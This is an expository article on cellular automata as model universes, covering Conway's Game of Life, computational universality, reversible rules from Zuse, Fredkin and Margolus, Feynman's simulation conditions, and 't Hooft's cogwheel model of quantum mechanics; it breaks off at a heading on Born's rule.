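# Cellular automata as model universes for physics and for embedded agents

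## What a cellular automaton is and how one can serve as a world

A cellular automaton is a regular grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, that all change at once by the same local rule. The mathematician John von Neumann devised the first one around 1950 to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam had suggested that he work with an abstract grid instead of real parts. Scientists have since used such grids to model traffic, fluids and the growth of cities. Some physicists and computer scientists have proposed that the physical universe is fundamentally a cellular automaton, or something close to one. These proposals are known as digital physics. Writers on agency have used one automaton, Conway's Game of Life, as a small world in which to ask what an agent is and how it could know where it is.

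### The definition

Four choices fix an automaton, in the scheme of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*: a lattice of cells, in any number of dimensions; a finite set of states; a neighbourhood, meaning the nearby cells that can affect a given cell; and a transition function that turns the states of the neighbourhood into the cell's next state. Write $s_t(x)$ for the state of cell $x$ at step $t$, and let $n_1, \dots, n_m$ be the offsets from a cell to the members of its neighbourhood. The update is then

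$$s_{t+1}(x) = \varphi\big(s_t(x+n_1), \dots, s_t(x+n_m)\big).$$

The function $\varphi$ has no index for place or time because the same rule applies to every cell at every step. The states of all cells at one step make up a configuration, which, together with the rule, determines every later configuration.

The smallest interesting case is a line of cells with two states, 0 and 1, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two nearest neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram catalogued and numbered them in the 1980s. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. A single 1 on a line of 0s then grows into a pattern of triangles nested inside triangles, which few people would guess from reading the rule.

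### The Game of Life

John Conway, a mathematician at Cambridge, arrived at Life after about two years of trying out rules on Go boards during tea and coffee breaks. The grid is square, a cell is either live (1) or dead (0), and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it, corners included. If $n$ is the number of live neighbours at step $t$, then

$$s_{t+1}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } n = 3, \text{ or if } n = 2 \text{ and } s_t(x) = 1; \quad \text{otherwise } s_{t+1}(x) = 0.$$

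At the next step, a dead cell with three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three stays live, and every other cell is dead.

Suppose that three live cells lie in a horizontal row, at positions (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cell just above the middle, at (0, 1), touches all three live cells and is born, and so is the one just below. The dead cells at (±1, ±1) touch only two live cells each, and those further out touch one or none, so they all stay dead. This leaves a vertical row of three, which by the same reasoning turns back into a horizontal one. Conway named this pattern the blinker. It also shows why all cells have to be updated simultaneously. A player who removed the two end cells before checking the middle one would find it without neighbours and kill it too. Gardner,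 in *The Game of Life, Part I*, the column that made Life famous in 1970, therefore advised players to use counters of two colours to avoid confusing newborn cells with old ones.

A few other patterns recur throughout the literature. The block is a two-by-two square of live cells. Each has three live neighbours and survives, no dead cell nearby touches more than two, and so nothing ever changes. The glider has five live cells and moves:

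```
t = 0      t = 1      t = 2      t = 3      t = 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

After four steps the glider's original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. The cells stay in place and only switch on and off, while the glider is the shape that persists through the switching. The eater, a seven-cell pattern that Bill Gosper of MIT found in 1971, stays still when left alone. When a glider runs into it, the glider disappears and the eater recovers its form. Gosper had already found the glider gun, which returns to its starting state every 30 steps and emits one new glider each time. Each glider adds five live cells, so the gun refuted Conway's conjecture that no finite pattern grows without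 limit, and won the $50 Conway had offered for settling it.

### How fast anything can spread

In one step, a change to a cell can affect only that cell and the eight around it. After $t$ steps, its effects lie within a square of side $2t+1$. Effects therefore spread by at most one cell per step in any direction a chess king can move. Conway called this maximum rate the speed of light, and players write it as $c$. Every cellular automaton has such a limit, set by the size of its neighbourhood.

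Objects may not be able to travel that fast. In Life, a finite pattern crossing empty space can travel no faster than $c/4$ diagonally and $c/2$ along a row or column. *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata* (Johnston, 2009) gives Conway's proof. Each cell $(x, y)$ is assigned the number $d = x + y$, so cells with equal $d$ lie on one diagonal. If every live cell has $d \le 0$ at step 0, a cell with $d = 1$ has exactly three neighbours with $d \le 0$ and can be born at step 1 if all three are live. A cell with $d = 2$ has only one such neighbour, so it cannot be born at step 1.

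The cell (1, 1), which has $d = 2$, cannot be live at step 2. It would need three live neighbours at step 1, and the only candidates are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). But (0, 1) and (1, 0) can both be born at step 1 only if (0, 0) and four of its neighbours were all live at step 0. A live cell with four live neighbours dies, so (0, 0) is dead at step 1 and (1, 1) stays dead at step 2. The same argument holds all along the diagonal, and cells beyond it have even fewer neighbours that could be live. The front therefore advances at most one diagonal line every two steps. Moving one cell diagonally raises $d$ by 2, so it takes at least four steps; moving one cell up or sideways raises $d$ by 1, so it takes at least two. The glider reaches the first limit, and the lightweight spaceship, a somewhat larger pattern, reaches the second.

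The proof assumes that the space ahead is empty. Gardner describes an infinite field of regularly spaced blocks in which a single live cell in the wrong place starts a collapse that spreads at the speed of light. The background, as well as the rule, therefore determines what can move and how fast.

### Computational universality

A system is computationally universal if, suitably set up, it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, and it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. To compute with Life, a programmer encodes the program and its data in the starting configuration, runs the grid, and decodes the answer from a later configuration.

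Conway wanted this property from the start and was not trying to imitate living things, as he told Thomas (2002) in *Games, Life and the Game of Life*. Von Neumann's automaton was universal, but it needed 29 states because von Neumann had added states whenever he wanted a new ability. Conway hoped to find a very simple rule with rich enough behaviour and then learn how to program it. The glider was encouraging because a computer has to send signals from one place to another. Within weeks his group had working logic gates and lacked only a steady source of gliders. Gosper's gun supplied one, and about two weeks later the groups at Cambridge and MIT had both shown that Life is universal.

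Universality limits prediction. Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, and it follows that none can decide whether an arbitrary Life pattern will eventually die out. Conway's example, which Gardner retells, is a Life machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and dies out if it finds one. At the time, nobody could say what would become of it, even with complete knowledge of the rule and the starting configuration. We now know that it would run forever, but only because Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved the theorem in 1994.

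A computationally universal automaton could simulate known physics, at least as far as physics is computable, but so could a laptop with enough memory. This ability is therefore not evidence that the universe is a cellular automaton. Computational universality also doesn't determine what a pattern can do to the cells around it. *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* contrasts it with a stronger property, physical universality, which is the ability to carry out, and not just compute, any transformation on any finite region of the grid.

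### Calculating tool, theory of nature, toy world

The claim that an automaton can model the world can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most ordinary way to use a cellular automaton as a world is to calculate physics that we already know. Researchers have built automata for fluids, magnets and turbulence, and they judge them by whether the large-scale numbers come out right. They don't conclude from a good match that water consists of square cells. Lattice gauge theory, Kenneth Wilson's 1974 method for calculating the forces between quarks on a four-dimensional lattice, also uses a grid as a tool for calculation. Gardner compared it to Life, but physicists make the lattice spacing smaller and smaller and keep only the results that survive. Tommaso Toffoli, a pioneer of automata in physics, argued in 1984 that automata could be more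 than a convenience. He pointed out that the usual practice turns nature into differential equations, divides the equations into discrete steps and then rounds off the numbers to fit a computer, and that an automaton would avoid this roundabout process. That is a good reason to try automata as a method, but it is a reason to think nature is discrete only if one already suspects that the differential equations are the approximation.

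Digital physics makes that further claim, and its four best-known proponents make it in different forms. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, proposed in 1967 that the universe computes its own evolution, possibly on a cellular automaton. Edward Fredkin held that every physical quantity, including space and time, is discrete and finite, and that physics at its lowest level works like an automaton. Wolfram proposes that one simple program generates all the known laws, and his later work replaces the fixed grid with a network that rewrites itself. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposes that quantum mechanics is a tool for making calculations about a deterministic world that is always in one definite state.

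Part of the motive for digital physics is discomfort with the continuum. Richard Feynman complained that, under the laws as we know them, a computer would need infinitely many operations to work out what happens in any region of space, however tiny, and he often guessed that the laws would turn out to be simple, like a checkerboard. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replies that nature need not be exactly computable. Andrew Ilachinski, who wrote a long survey of the field, imagines someone who sees only the output of Wolfram's Rule 110, in which small structures travel and collide on a regular background. This observer would start cataloguing "particles" and their interactions and would probably never suspect the one-line rule underneath. Our own position might be similar, but this only shows that digital physics is hard to rule out and doesn't give us a reason to believe it. The physicists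 David Deutsch and Lucien Hardy think quantum theory points towards a continuous world. A derivation of today's physics from an automaton would settle matters in favour of digital physics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no agreed derivation exists.

A toy world doesn't have to resemble real physics to be useful in an argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses Life to attack the idea that if everything is determined, then everything is inevitable. The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* reconstructs his argument. An observer can predict a Life grid cell by cell, which is exact but slow, or in terms of gliders and eaters, which is fast but only usually right, since stray debris can wreck a glider. Avoiding harm is a concept that belongs to the second, higher level. Since Life is universal, it could contain patterns whose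 systems for avoiding harm are as elaborate as ours, and the underlying rule would still be deterministic. Dennett imagines a critic who objects that this is not real avoidance, because real avoidance changes something that was going to happen. He replies by asking in what sense a ball that a person dodges was ever "going to" hit. One can dispute that reply, but not on the grounds that real space isn't a square grid.

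Dennett needs only a counterexample, so a single deterministic world is enough for his argument. Someone who uses Life to support a general claim about agents, such as that small machines can or cannot take control of large surroundings, needs Life to resemble our world in the respects the claim depends on.

### What real physics has that Life lacks

Life differs from known physics in at least four respects that matter for these purposes.

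As far as we know, the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, meaning that a complete description of the present would determine both the past and the future. Life is not reversible. A grid with one live cell and an empty grid both become empty at the next step, so an empty grid could have come from either. Some configurations, called "Gardens of Eden", have no predecessor and can occur only at the start. Roger Banks found the first one in 1971, in a rectangle of 9 by 33 cells.

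Physics also has conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. The number of live cells in Life is not conserved, because a glider gun increases it forever without any input.

Quantum correlations are harder for a cellular automaton to reproduce. A cell in an automaton such as Life is always in one definite state, and influence passes only between neighbours. John Bell proved in 1964 that no theory with those two features can reproduce all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts between distant measurements, unless the experimenters' choices of what to measure are correlated with the hidden states of the particles. Experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions.

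Physical laws also have symmetries that a square grid lacks. They are isotropic, meaning they pick out no special direction, and Lorentz invariant, meaning they are the same for all uniformly moving observers, as in special relativity. A square grid has preferred axes and a built-in state of rest. The speed limits above, for example, depend on direction. In straight-line distance, the fastest pattern along a row covers half a cell width per step, while the fastest one along a diagonal covers only about 0.35.

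A proponent of digital physics has to recover all four from some better rule, or explain why experiments have not detected that one of them fails. Someone who only wants to calculate can settle for a good approximation. The builder of a toy world may drop any of them, but doing so sometimes has drawbacks. For example, a machine in Life can destroy debris without leaving a trace, whereas a machine in a reversible world would need somewhere to put the information about the debris.

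## Reversible rules and conserved quantities: the proposals of Zuse and Fredkin

Konrad Zuse published the first detailed case for digital physics as a paper in 1967 and a short book two years later, both titled *Rechnender Raum* (*Calculating Space*). Zuse (1969) asked whether nature is digital, analog or a hybrid of the two. He had built computers since the 1930s, and his doubts about the continuum came from computing. In classical mechanics, an exact description of the present fixes both the past and the future. But an exact description requires infinitely many decimal places, so even a tiny region would have to hold infinite information. Collisions between gas molecules magnify every rounding error, so a machine with finitely many digits soon departs from the true paths. Zuse asked whether physicists were justified in assuming a model of nature that no computer could reproduce. In his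 view, quantum mechanics did not remove the difficulty, because it makes some quantities discrete but keeps differential equations for continuous fields.

### Zuse's digital particles

Programmers normally choose a grid fine enough for the discrete equations to approximate the continuous ones. Zuse did the opposite and made everything as coarse as he could. His first example is a gas in a narrow cylinder, with whole-number pressures $p$ at the points 0, 1, 2, … and whole-number velocities $v$ halfway between them. At each step, pressure differences change the velocities, and then the new velocities change the pressures:

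$$v(i+\tfrac12) \leftarrow v(i+\tfrac12) - \big[p(i+1) - p(i)\big]$$

$$p(i) \leftarrow p(i) - \big[v(i+\tfrac12) - v(i-\tfrac12)\big]$$

Suppose that $p(0) = 1$, $v(-\tfrac12) = 1$ and everything else is 0. The first line turns $v(-\tfrac12)$ into 0 and $v(\tfrac12)$ into 1. The second then turns $p(0)$ into 0 and $p(1)$ into 1. The pair of 1s has moved one place to the right, and it keeps moving one place per step. Zuse called this kind of travelling disturbance a digital particle. Like a glider, it is a pattern that persists while the individual values change.

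Under this rule two particles pass through each other unaffected, because their effects add. Real particles react, so Zuse capped the values at +1 and −1, which makes 1 + 1 equal to 1. Two approaching particles then either cross unhindered or linger briefly before two particles fly apart, depending on how the distance between them fits the grid. An observer who could not see the grid would call the outcome random, with a probability of 1/2 for each result. In another version, Zuse divided the differences by three and rounded them, which produced a particle that moves at a third of the maximum speed and changes shape over a cycle of three steps. He compared the difficulty of reading its position from a single phase of this cycle to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model is deterministic. The comparison is loose, since anyone who knows all the cell values knows everything about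 the particle.

In two dimensions, Zuse used arrows on a square grid. A single arrow moves one point per step in the direction it points. When two perpendicular arrows leave the same point, they swap directions at the next points they reach, which produces a particle that travels diagonally. Arrows of unequal length give other directions. For example, a pair with lengths in the ratio 5 to 2 moves along a line with that slope and repeats every seven steps. Some arrows lock into stationary "pockets" on four neighbouring points. These pockets are permanent and can destroy particles, so all particles in such a cosmos would eventually turn into pockets. Zuse concluded that the model was of little use.

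The pockets are one sign that these collisions lose information. Zuse worked out another case, in which two particles carrying 12 bits in total merge into one that can hold only 8. He did not consider this loss fatal. He knew that some automata, such as a counter, have a definite past as well as a definite future, but he thought that simulating a whole world with two-way determinism was an unsolvable problem because it would require infinite accuracy. He was mistaken, because his own gas rule is exactly reversible without the cap on values. To undo a step, one recovers the old pressures from the new velocities, and then the old velocities from the old pressures. The values are whole numbers, so no rounding error accumulates.

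### How Life loses its past

Life loses information even more readily. The computer scientist Aaronson points out that once a lone live cell has died, no machinery elsewhere on the grid could ever detect that it had existed. An automaton loses information in this way when two configurations that differ in finitely many cells have the same successor. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved in the early 1960s that this happens exactly when the automaton has Gardens of Eden, which are configurations without a predecessor.

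In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a configuration that has a predecessor but no "grandfather" (a predecessor two steps back). The problem stayed open until 2016, when a user of the ConwayLife forum found configurations with exactly one, two and three generations of ancestors. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) proved that for every $n$, some configuration has an $n$th predecessor but no $(n+1)$th.

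Their proof starts from a pattern that they call köynnös, Finnish for "vine", which fills the plane with copies of this block:

```
O O O . . .
. O . O O O
. . . . O .
```

Every live cell in the vine has three live neighbours and every dead cell has four, so nothing changes. With the help of a computer search, Salo and Törmä showed that the vine has no predecessor except itself. They also showed that any finite disturbance in it spreads one column left and one column right at every step.

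If we change one cell of the vine and run Life for $n$ steps, the result has an $n$th predecessor, the vine with that one cell changed, but no $(n+1)$th. Whichever predecessors we choose as we go back from the result, the disturbance must lose a column on each side per step. It is at most one column wide after $n$ steps back, and gone after one more. The $(n+1)$th predecessor would therefore have to be the undisturbed vine, which never changes and so cannot lead to the result.

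A large enough finite piece of the result has the same property. It can appear in a Life grid no later than $n$ steps after the start, so an inhabitant who found it would know the world was at most $n$ steps old.

### Fredkin's finite nature

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT and later a physics professor at Boston University, made reversibility a central requirement. In *Finite Nature* (1992), he assumed that every finite volume of space-time has only finitely many possible states. His main argument was that physicists had once thought matter, electricity, light and angular momentum were continuous, but each turned out to be discrete. He expected that space and time would also turn out to be discrete.

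Discreteness in what we measure doesn't show that the underlying laws are discrete. The discrete energy levels of an atom, for example, follow from a continuous wave equation.

Fredkin took the hypothesis literally. If a particle has one of many possible momenta, then digits somewhere must represent that momentum, and a good enough microscope would reveal them. If the cells are about one Planck length across, or $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ cm, an electron's momentum would be spread over a volume containing more than $10^{75}$ bits, though only a tiny fraction of them would represent it. Fredkin also concluded that moving particles need a fixed background against which to register their velocity, though he acknowledged that experiments had found none. He described randomness as "unknowable determinism" because information enters every region from all sides, and nobody inside the world can collect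 enough of it to predict what will happen.

Fredkin called this programme Digital Mechanics. Its two main requirements, computational universality and reversibility, both appear in the title of his 1990 paper, *An informational process based on reversible universal cellular automata*. Synytsia traces the same digital cosmology through Fredkin's later philosophical writings, up to *An Introduction to Digital Philosophy* in 2003.

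Fredkin postulated a law of conservation of information, under which the present state must always contain enough information to run the world backwards along the exact path it took. This is easy to imagine in continuous physics, because an effect can become arbitrarily small without disappearing. Fredkin's example is a rock that rolled down a hill on the Moon two billion years ago and, through its minute gravitational pull, is why an asteroid hits the Earth five years from now. In a digital world, an effect must change at least one digit or vanish, so the rule itself has to guarantee that no effect vanishes.

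Fredkin considered a three-dimensional grid in which a cell's next state depends on its six nearest neighbours and on its own previous state. With three states per cell, these seven inputs have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, while the output has only three possible values. Information need not be lost, because each input also contributes to the next states of other cells. The world is reversible if, for any fixed states of the neighbours, different previous states of a cell always lead to different next states. A second function can then recover the cell's previous state from its next state and the same six neighbours.

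### The second-order rule

There is a simple way to meet this condition, which Margolus (1984), in *Physics-like Models of Computation*, credits to Fredkin. Take cells with two states and any function $f$ of a neighbourhood, however irreversible it would be as an ordinary rule. Then let

$$s_{t+1}(x) = f\big(N_t(x)\big) \oplus s_{t-1}(x),$$

where $N_t(x)$ stands for the states in the neighbourhood of $x$ at step $t$, and $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Applying XOR with the same value twice changes nothing, so combining both sides with $f(N_t(x))$ gives

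$$s_{t-1}(x) = f\big(N_t(x)\big) \oplus s_{t+1}(x).$$

The inverse is the same rule with past and future exchanged, so $f$ does not need to be invertible, and even the function from Life would work. However, a complete description of the world now requires two successive configurations.

For example, take a line of cells and let $f$ be 1 if at least one of the two nearest neighbours is 1. As an ordinary rule this would be irreversible, since a line of all 1s and the same line with a single 0 would both become all 1s. Begin the second-order version with an empty line followed by a single live cell:

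```
step 0   . . . . . . .
step 1   . . . O . . .
step 2   . . O . O . .
step 3   . O . . . O .
step 4   O . . . . . O
```

At step 2, both neighbours of the middle cell are live, so $f = 1$. The middle cell was live at step 1, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so it is dead at step 3. Going backwards, combining the same $f = 1$ with the 0 at step 3 gives 1, the middle cell's state at step 1. Doing this for every cell recovers steps 2, 1 and 0 from steps 3 and 4. Going back further gives a live middle cell at step −1 and one live cell on each side of it at step −2. The full history is therefore two pulses that approach, meet and separate.

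Zuse's uncapped gas rule has the same form. Eliminating the velocities from his two equations leaves $p_{t+1}(i) = p_t(i-1) + p_t(i+1) - p_{t-1}(i)$, with subtraction in place of XOR.

### The block rule and the billiard-ball model

Margolus's other construction divides a square grid into blocks of two by two cells. The rule replaces the contents of each block according to a fixed table in which no two contents have the same replacement. At the next step, the dividing lines shift by one cell horizontally and vertically, so that each new block takes one cell from each of four old ones, and the rule applies the table again. Without the shift, nothing could leave its block. Since the table is one-to-one, reading it backwards and taking the two divisions in reverse order undoes every step.

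In Margolus's best-known table, a single live cell in a block jumps to the opposite corner, and two live cells on one diagonal move to the other diagonal. All other blocks stay as they are. A lone live cell in the upper left corner of its block jumps to the lower right. After the dividing lines shift, it is in the upper left corner of a new block and jumps again, so it keeps moving down and to the right. Its direction depends on which corner of the current block it occupies. No entry in the table creates or removes live cells, so their number never changes.

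Margolus designed this rule as a digital counterpart of Fredkin's billiard-ball model, in which hard balls on a frictionless table carry out computations. A ball at a certain place and time represents 1, and its absence represents 0. Two paths, A and B, cross at a point where balls would collide. If both balls are present, they knock each other onto two outer paths. If only one is present, it continues on its original path, which is one of two inner paths. A ball on either outer path therefore means "A and B", while a ball on an inner path means "A and not B" or "B and not A", depending on the path. Mirrors guide the balls from one crossing to the next, and enough crossings can compute any logical function. The number of balls never changes, and the outputs always determine the inputs.

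With real balls, small errors in aim would grow at every collision, but positions on a grid are exact. Durand-Lose (1998), in *About the Universality of the Billiard ball model*, proved that Margolus's automaton is computationally universal by building circuits in it that simulate a simple kind of universal machine. A reversible world can therefore compute anything a Turing machine can.

### Why disorder grows anyway

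Reversible laws seem to conflict with everyday experience, in which gases spread out and never gather in a corner again. Zuse suspected that rounding errors in a digital world might produce this one-way behaviour. Margolus explained it without relying on rounding errors or lost information.

He argues by counting configurations. Suppose Margolus's block rule runs on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with opposite edges joined and 10 live cells. These cells can be arranged in about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways. Only 3.3 million of these arrangements, about one in five million, have all 10 live cells inside a given quarter of the grid. The rule never sends two configurations to the same successor, so at most 3.3 million starting configurations can have all their live cells in that quarter after any given number of steps. A configuration chosen at random will almost certainly look just as random later.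 Disorderly configurations vastly outnumber orderly ones, and a configuration that starts out orderly usually becomes disorderly if the rule lets information spread.

The original information survives as correlations between many distant cells. Margolus compares this to having two copies of a document. A reversible process that acts on both together could turn them into one copy and a stack of blank paper, because the second copy is redundant, but two separate processes that each act on one copy could not. Creatures inside the automaton can examine and change only small regions, so they cannot use the scattered correlations to restore order, and for them entropy has increased. The increase depends on an orderly start as well as on the rule. If someone reversed the motion of every particle, the disorder would shrink again.

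A closed finite world under a reversible rule must also eventually return to its starting configuration, but this can take a very large number of steps. Zuse estimated that the universe has at least $10^{123}$ cells of one bit each, and therefore at least $2^{10^{123}}$ possible states. The universe has had time for only about $10^{41}$ steps.

### Which conservation laws come easily

In one sense, every reversible automaton has as many conserved quantities as it has cells, because running the rule backwards recovers each cell's initial state. Physicists want a more useful kind of quantity, one they can add up region by region from the present state alone. The number of particles is the easiest to get, because a designer only has to choose a table that preserves it. The rule doesn't have to be reversible. Margolus notes that a block table could preserve the number of live cells while sending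 different arrangements to the same result.

Energy conservation is harder to obtain. In Zuse's uncapped gas model, a single unit of pressure with no velocity spreads into a row of alternating +1s and −1s. Total pressure stays at 1, but the sum of the squared pressures, a natural measure of potential energy, grows from 1 to 3 to 5. Zuse recognised this as a departure from physics. Margolus found a conserved quantity resembling energy in a one-dimensional second-order rule in which $f$ is 1 when a cell matches both its neighbours. Irregularities in a repeating background travel along the line as signals. When two collide, the number of moving signals temporarily falls, but another local count rises by the same amount. Margolus likened the two counts to kinetic and potential energy. The comparison is apt, but he found the conserved sum by studying this particular rule, and other rules might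 not have one.

Margolus's billiard-ball automaton does not conserve momentum. Suppose one live cell is travelling down and to the right, another is travelling down and to the left, and they arrive side by side in the top row of the same block. The rule table leaves two adjacent live cells where they are. When the dividing lines shift, each cell is in the corner of its new block from which it will travel back the way it came. Both cells were moving down and are now moving up, so their total momentum has changed sign, although the number of particles is the same.

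In continuous physics, the conservation of energy and momentum follows from symmetries. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same under arbitrarily small shifts in time, and momentum if they stay the same under arbitrarily small shifts in space. A lattice allows shifts only by whole steps and whole cells, so her theorem does not apply in its usual form. Designers can still build momentum conservation into a rule by allowing only collisions that preserve it, as they do in automata that simulate fluids. That is enough for a simulation, but a theory of nature would also have to explain why the world follows one of these carefully chosen rules.

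### Feynman's conditions for an exact simulation

Richard Feynman took up these ideas in a 1981 lecture at a conference hosted by Fredkin's group at MIT. According to Margolus, Feynman and Fredkin had long, heated debates about whether nature could work like a cellular automaton. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) said that Fredkin had inspired his entire interest in the subject. Feynman set aside the usual approximate calculations and asked what it would take for a computer to do exactly what nature does.

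Feynman's first condition was that a finite number of logical operations must account for everything that happens in a finite volume of space and time. Known physics does not meet this condition, which was his complaint about the continuum. He concluded that if an exact simulation is possible, then "physical law is wrong". He thought this made the question worth studying, because it suggested specific changes to the laws, such as replacing continuous space with a lattice. He expected a lattice to make the speed of light depend slightly on direction, and he wanted any proposal to say by how much, so that experimenters could test it. He also thought that work on reversible computing had refuted the objection that natural laws are reversible while computer rules are not.

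His other condition was that the number of computer elements should grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time they simulate. If doubling the volume required an exponentially larger machine, he would consider that "against the rules".

Cellular automata satisfy this condition easily, because each new region needs only its own cells. But Feynman stressed that the real task was to simulate quantum physics. Describing the general quantum state of $n$ particles with two states each takes $2^n$ numbers, so each additional particle doubles that number. An automaton that met Feynman's condition could not store this description for a large system and would have to produce quantum behaviour in some other way.

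## Getting quantum mechanics from a deterministic automaton: 't Hooft's construction

Gerard 't Hooft, a physicist who shared the 1999 Nobel Prize for work on particle theory, has spent years trying to show how a deterministic automaton could produce quantum behaviour. In *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014), he treats quantum mechanics as a tool for making predictions about such a world, whose details we cannot see. He calls the theory "highly speculative".

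### States as vectors

A quantum state is a list of complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible outcome of a measurement. By Born's rule, the squared size of an amplitude is the probability of that outcome. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8$i$ give probabilities of 36% and 64%. A state with more than one non-zero amplitude is a superposition. A superposition is more than ordinary uncertainty because amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel, while probabilities can only add.

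Between measurements, a quantum state evolves unitarily. A matrix $U$ multiplies its list of amplitudes, the probabilities still add up to one, and another matrix can undo the change. The evolution is also linear, so each part of a superposition evolves as it would alone, and the results add.

The update rule of any reversible automaton on a finite grid can be written as a unitary matrix. We can represent each configuration by a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere. Each configuration has exactly one predecessor, so the rule permutes the configurations, and its matrix has a single 1 in every row and column and 0s elsewhere. Such a permutation matrix is always unitary.

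### The cogwheel model

't Hooft's simplest example is a cogwheel, which steps through $N$ states in a cycle. Number the states (or teeth) from 0 to $N-1$, and let each step take a time $\delta t$. With four teeth, the step is

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To find the energies, we need the eigenvectors of $U$, which are the lists that $U$ changes only by multiplying every entry by the same number. Let $v_k$ be the list whose entry for tooth $n$ is $e^{2\pi i k n/N}/\sqrt{N}$. The matrix moves every entry one place along, so the new entry $n$ is the old entry $n-1$, which equals the old entry $n$ times $e^{-2\pi i k/N}$. Therefore

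$$U v_k = e^{-2\pi i k/N}\, v_k, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1.$$

In quantum mechanics, a state of definite energy $E$ picks up a factor $e^{-iE\,\delta t}$ in a time $\delta t$, in units where Planck's constant $\hbar$ is 1. Matching the exponents gives

$$E_k = \frac{2\pi k}{N\,\delta t}.$$

The energies form a ladder with equal spacing. For $N = 4$:

| $k$ | $2v_k$ | Eigenvalue | $E_k\,\delta t$ |
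|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, $i$, −1, −$i$) | −$i$ | π/2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 | π |
| 3 | (1, −$i$, −1, $i$) | $i$ | 3π/2 |

As a check, shifting the entries of (1, $i$, −1, −$i$) one place to the right gives (−$i$, 1, $i$, −1), which is −$i$ times the original.

Suppose the cogwheel starts on tooth 0. This state is a superposition of energy states, $\tfrac12(v_0 + v_1 + v_2 + v_3)$. One step multiplies the four parts by 1, −$i$, −1 and $i$. The amplitude for tooth 0 becomes $\tfrac14(1 - i - 1 + i) = 0$, and the amplitude for tooth 1 becomes $\tfrac14(1+1+1+1) = 1$. The amplitudes interfere as in any quantum calculation, and the wheel is certainly on tooth 1.

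The Schrödinger equation describes evolution in continuous time, so it also assigns amplitudes between the ticks. Half a step after the start, it gives teeth 0 and 1 a probability of about 43% each and the other two about 7% each, although the cogwheel has no state at that moment. 't Hooft considers this harmless if $\delta t$ is close to the Planck time, about $10^{-43}$ seconds, because nobody could observe the difference.

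As we add teeth while keeping the period $T = N\,\delta t$ fixed, the energies become $2\pi k/T$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ A quantum harmonic oscillator, such as an idealised mass on a spring, has energies $(2\pi/T)(k + \tfrac12)$. These are the same levels shifted up by a constant, which has no observable effect on an isolated oscillator. The cogwheel's position becomes an angle that turns at a constant rate, so 't Hooft describes the oscillator as really a deterministic system. The limit needs care because the oscillator has a lowest energy but no highest. He had trouble mapping one system directly onto the other and now uses an intermediate model with finitely many levels.

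Every configuration of a finite reversible automaton eventually recurs, so the configurations form separate cycles, or cogwheels. Each cycle has evenly spaced energy levels, and the spacing depends on the cycle's length. Because the automaton never leaves its cycle, we can also shift each cycle's energies by a different constant, and the combined energies can look quite irregular. Every finite reversible rule can be translated into quantum mechanics this way, so the translation is not evidence that our world runs on such a rule. To provide that evidence, 't Hooft needs a rule whose energies and interactions match those of real particles.

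### Beables and templates

't Hooft calls the states that the world can really be in ontological states. He sorts the operators of quantum mechanics, which are matrices that act on states, by what they do to these ontological states:

- A beable gives a property that has a definite value in every ontological state, such as the number of the cogwheel's tooth.
- A changeable turns one ontological state into another, as the step $U$ does.
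- A superimposable turns an ontological state into a superposition. The cogwheel's Hamiltonian, the operator whose eigenvalues are the energies, turns tooth 0 into a combination of all four teeth.

A cogwheel on a definite tooth therefore has no definite energy. To show that this isn't mysterious, 't Hooft defines an operator that swaps Earth and Mars. Swapping them twice changes nothing, so the operator's eigenvalues are +1 and −1, and by the usual rules of quantum mechanics the operator is measurable. The planets have positions and velocities, but nobody thinks the solar system also has a hidden value of +1 or −1 for this quantity.

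't Hooft gives the name "templates" to the quantum states that physicists normally use, such as those of a hydrogen atom. A template is a superposition of ontological states, but the superposition exists only in the calculation. The world is always in one of these ontological states, and the squared size of each state's amplitude is the probability that the world is in that state.

Even empty space is a template in this scheme, which 't Hooft argues from radioactive decay. Identical particles decay at different times and send their products in different directions. If each particle were like a glider crossing an empty grid, every possible decay would need its own kind of glider, requiring millions or billions of kinds. He concludes that the vacuum must be full of rapidly changing data, arranged differently each time, which strike the particle and act as a random number generator.

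### Born's rule and collapse

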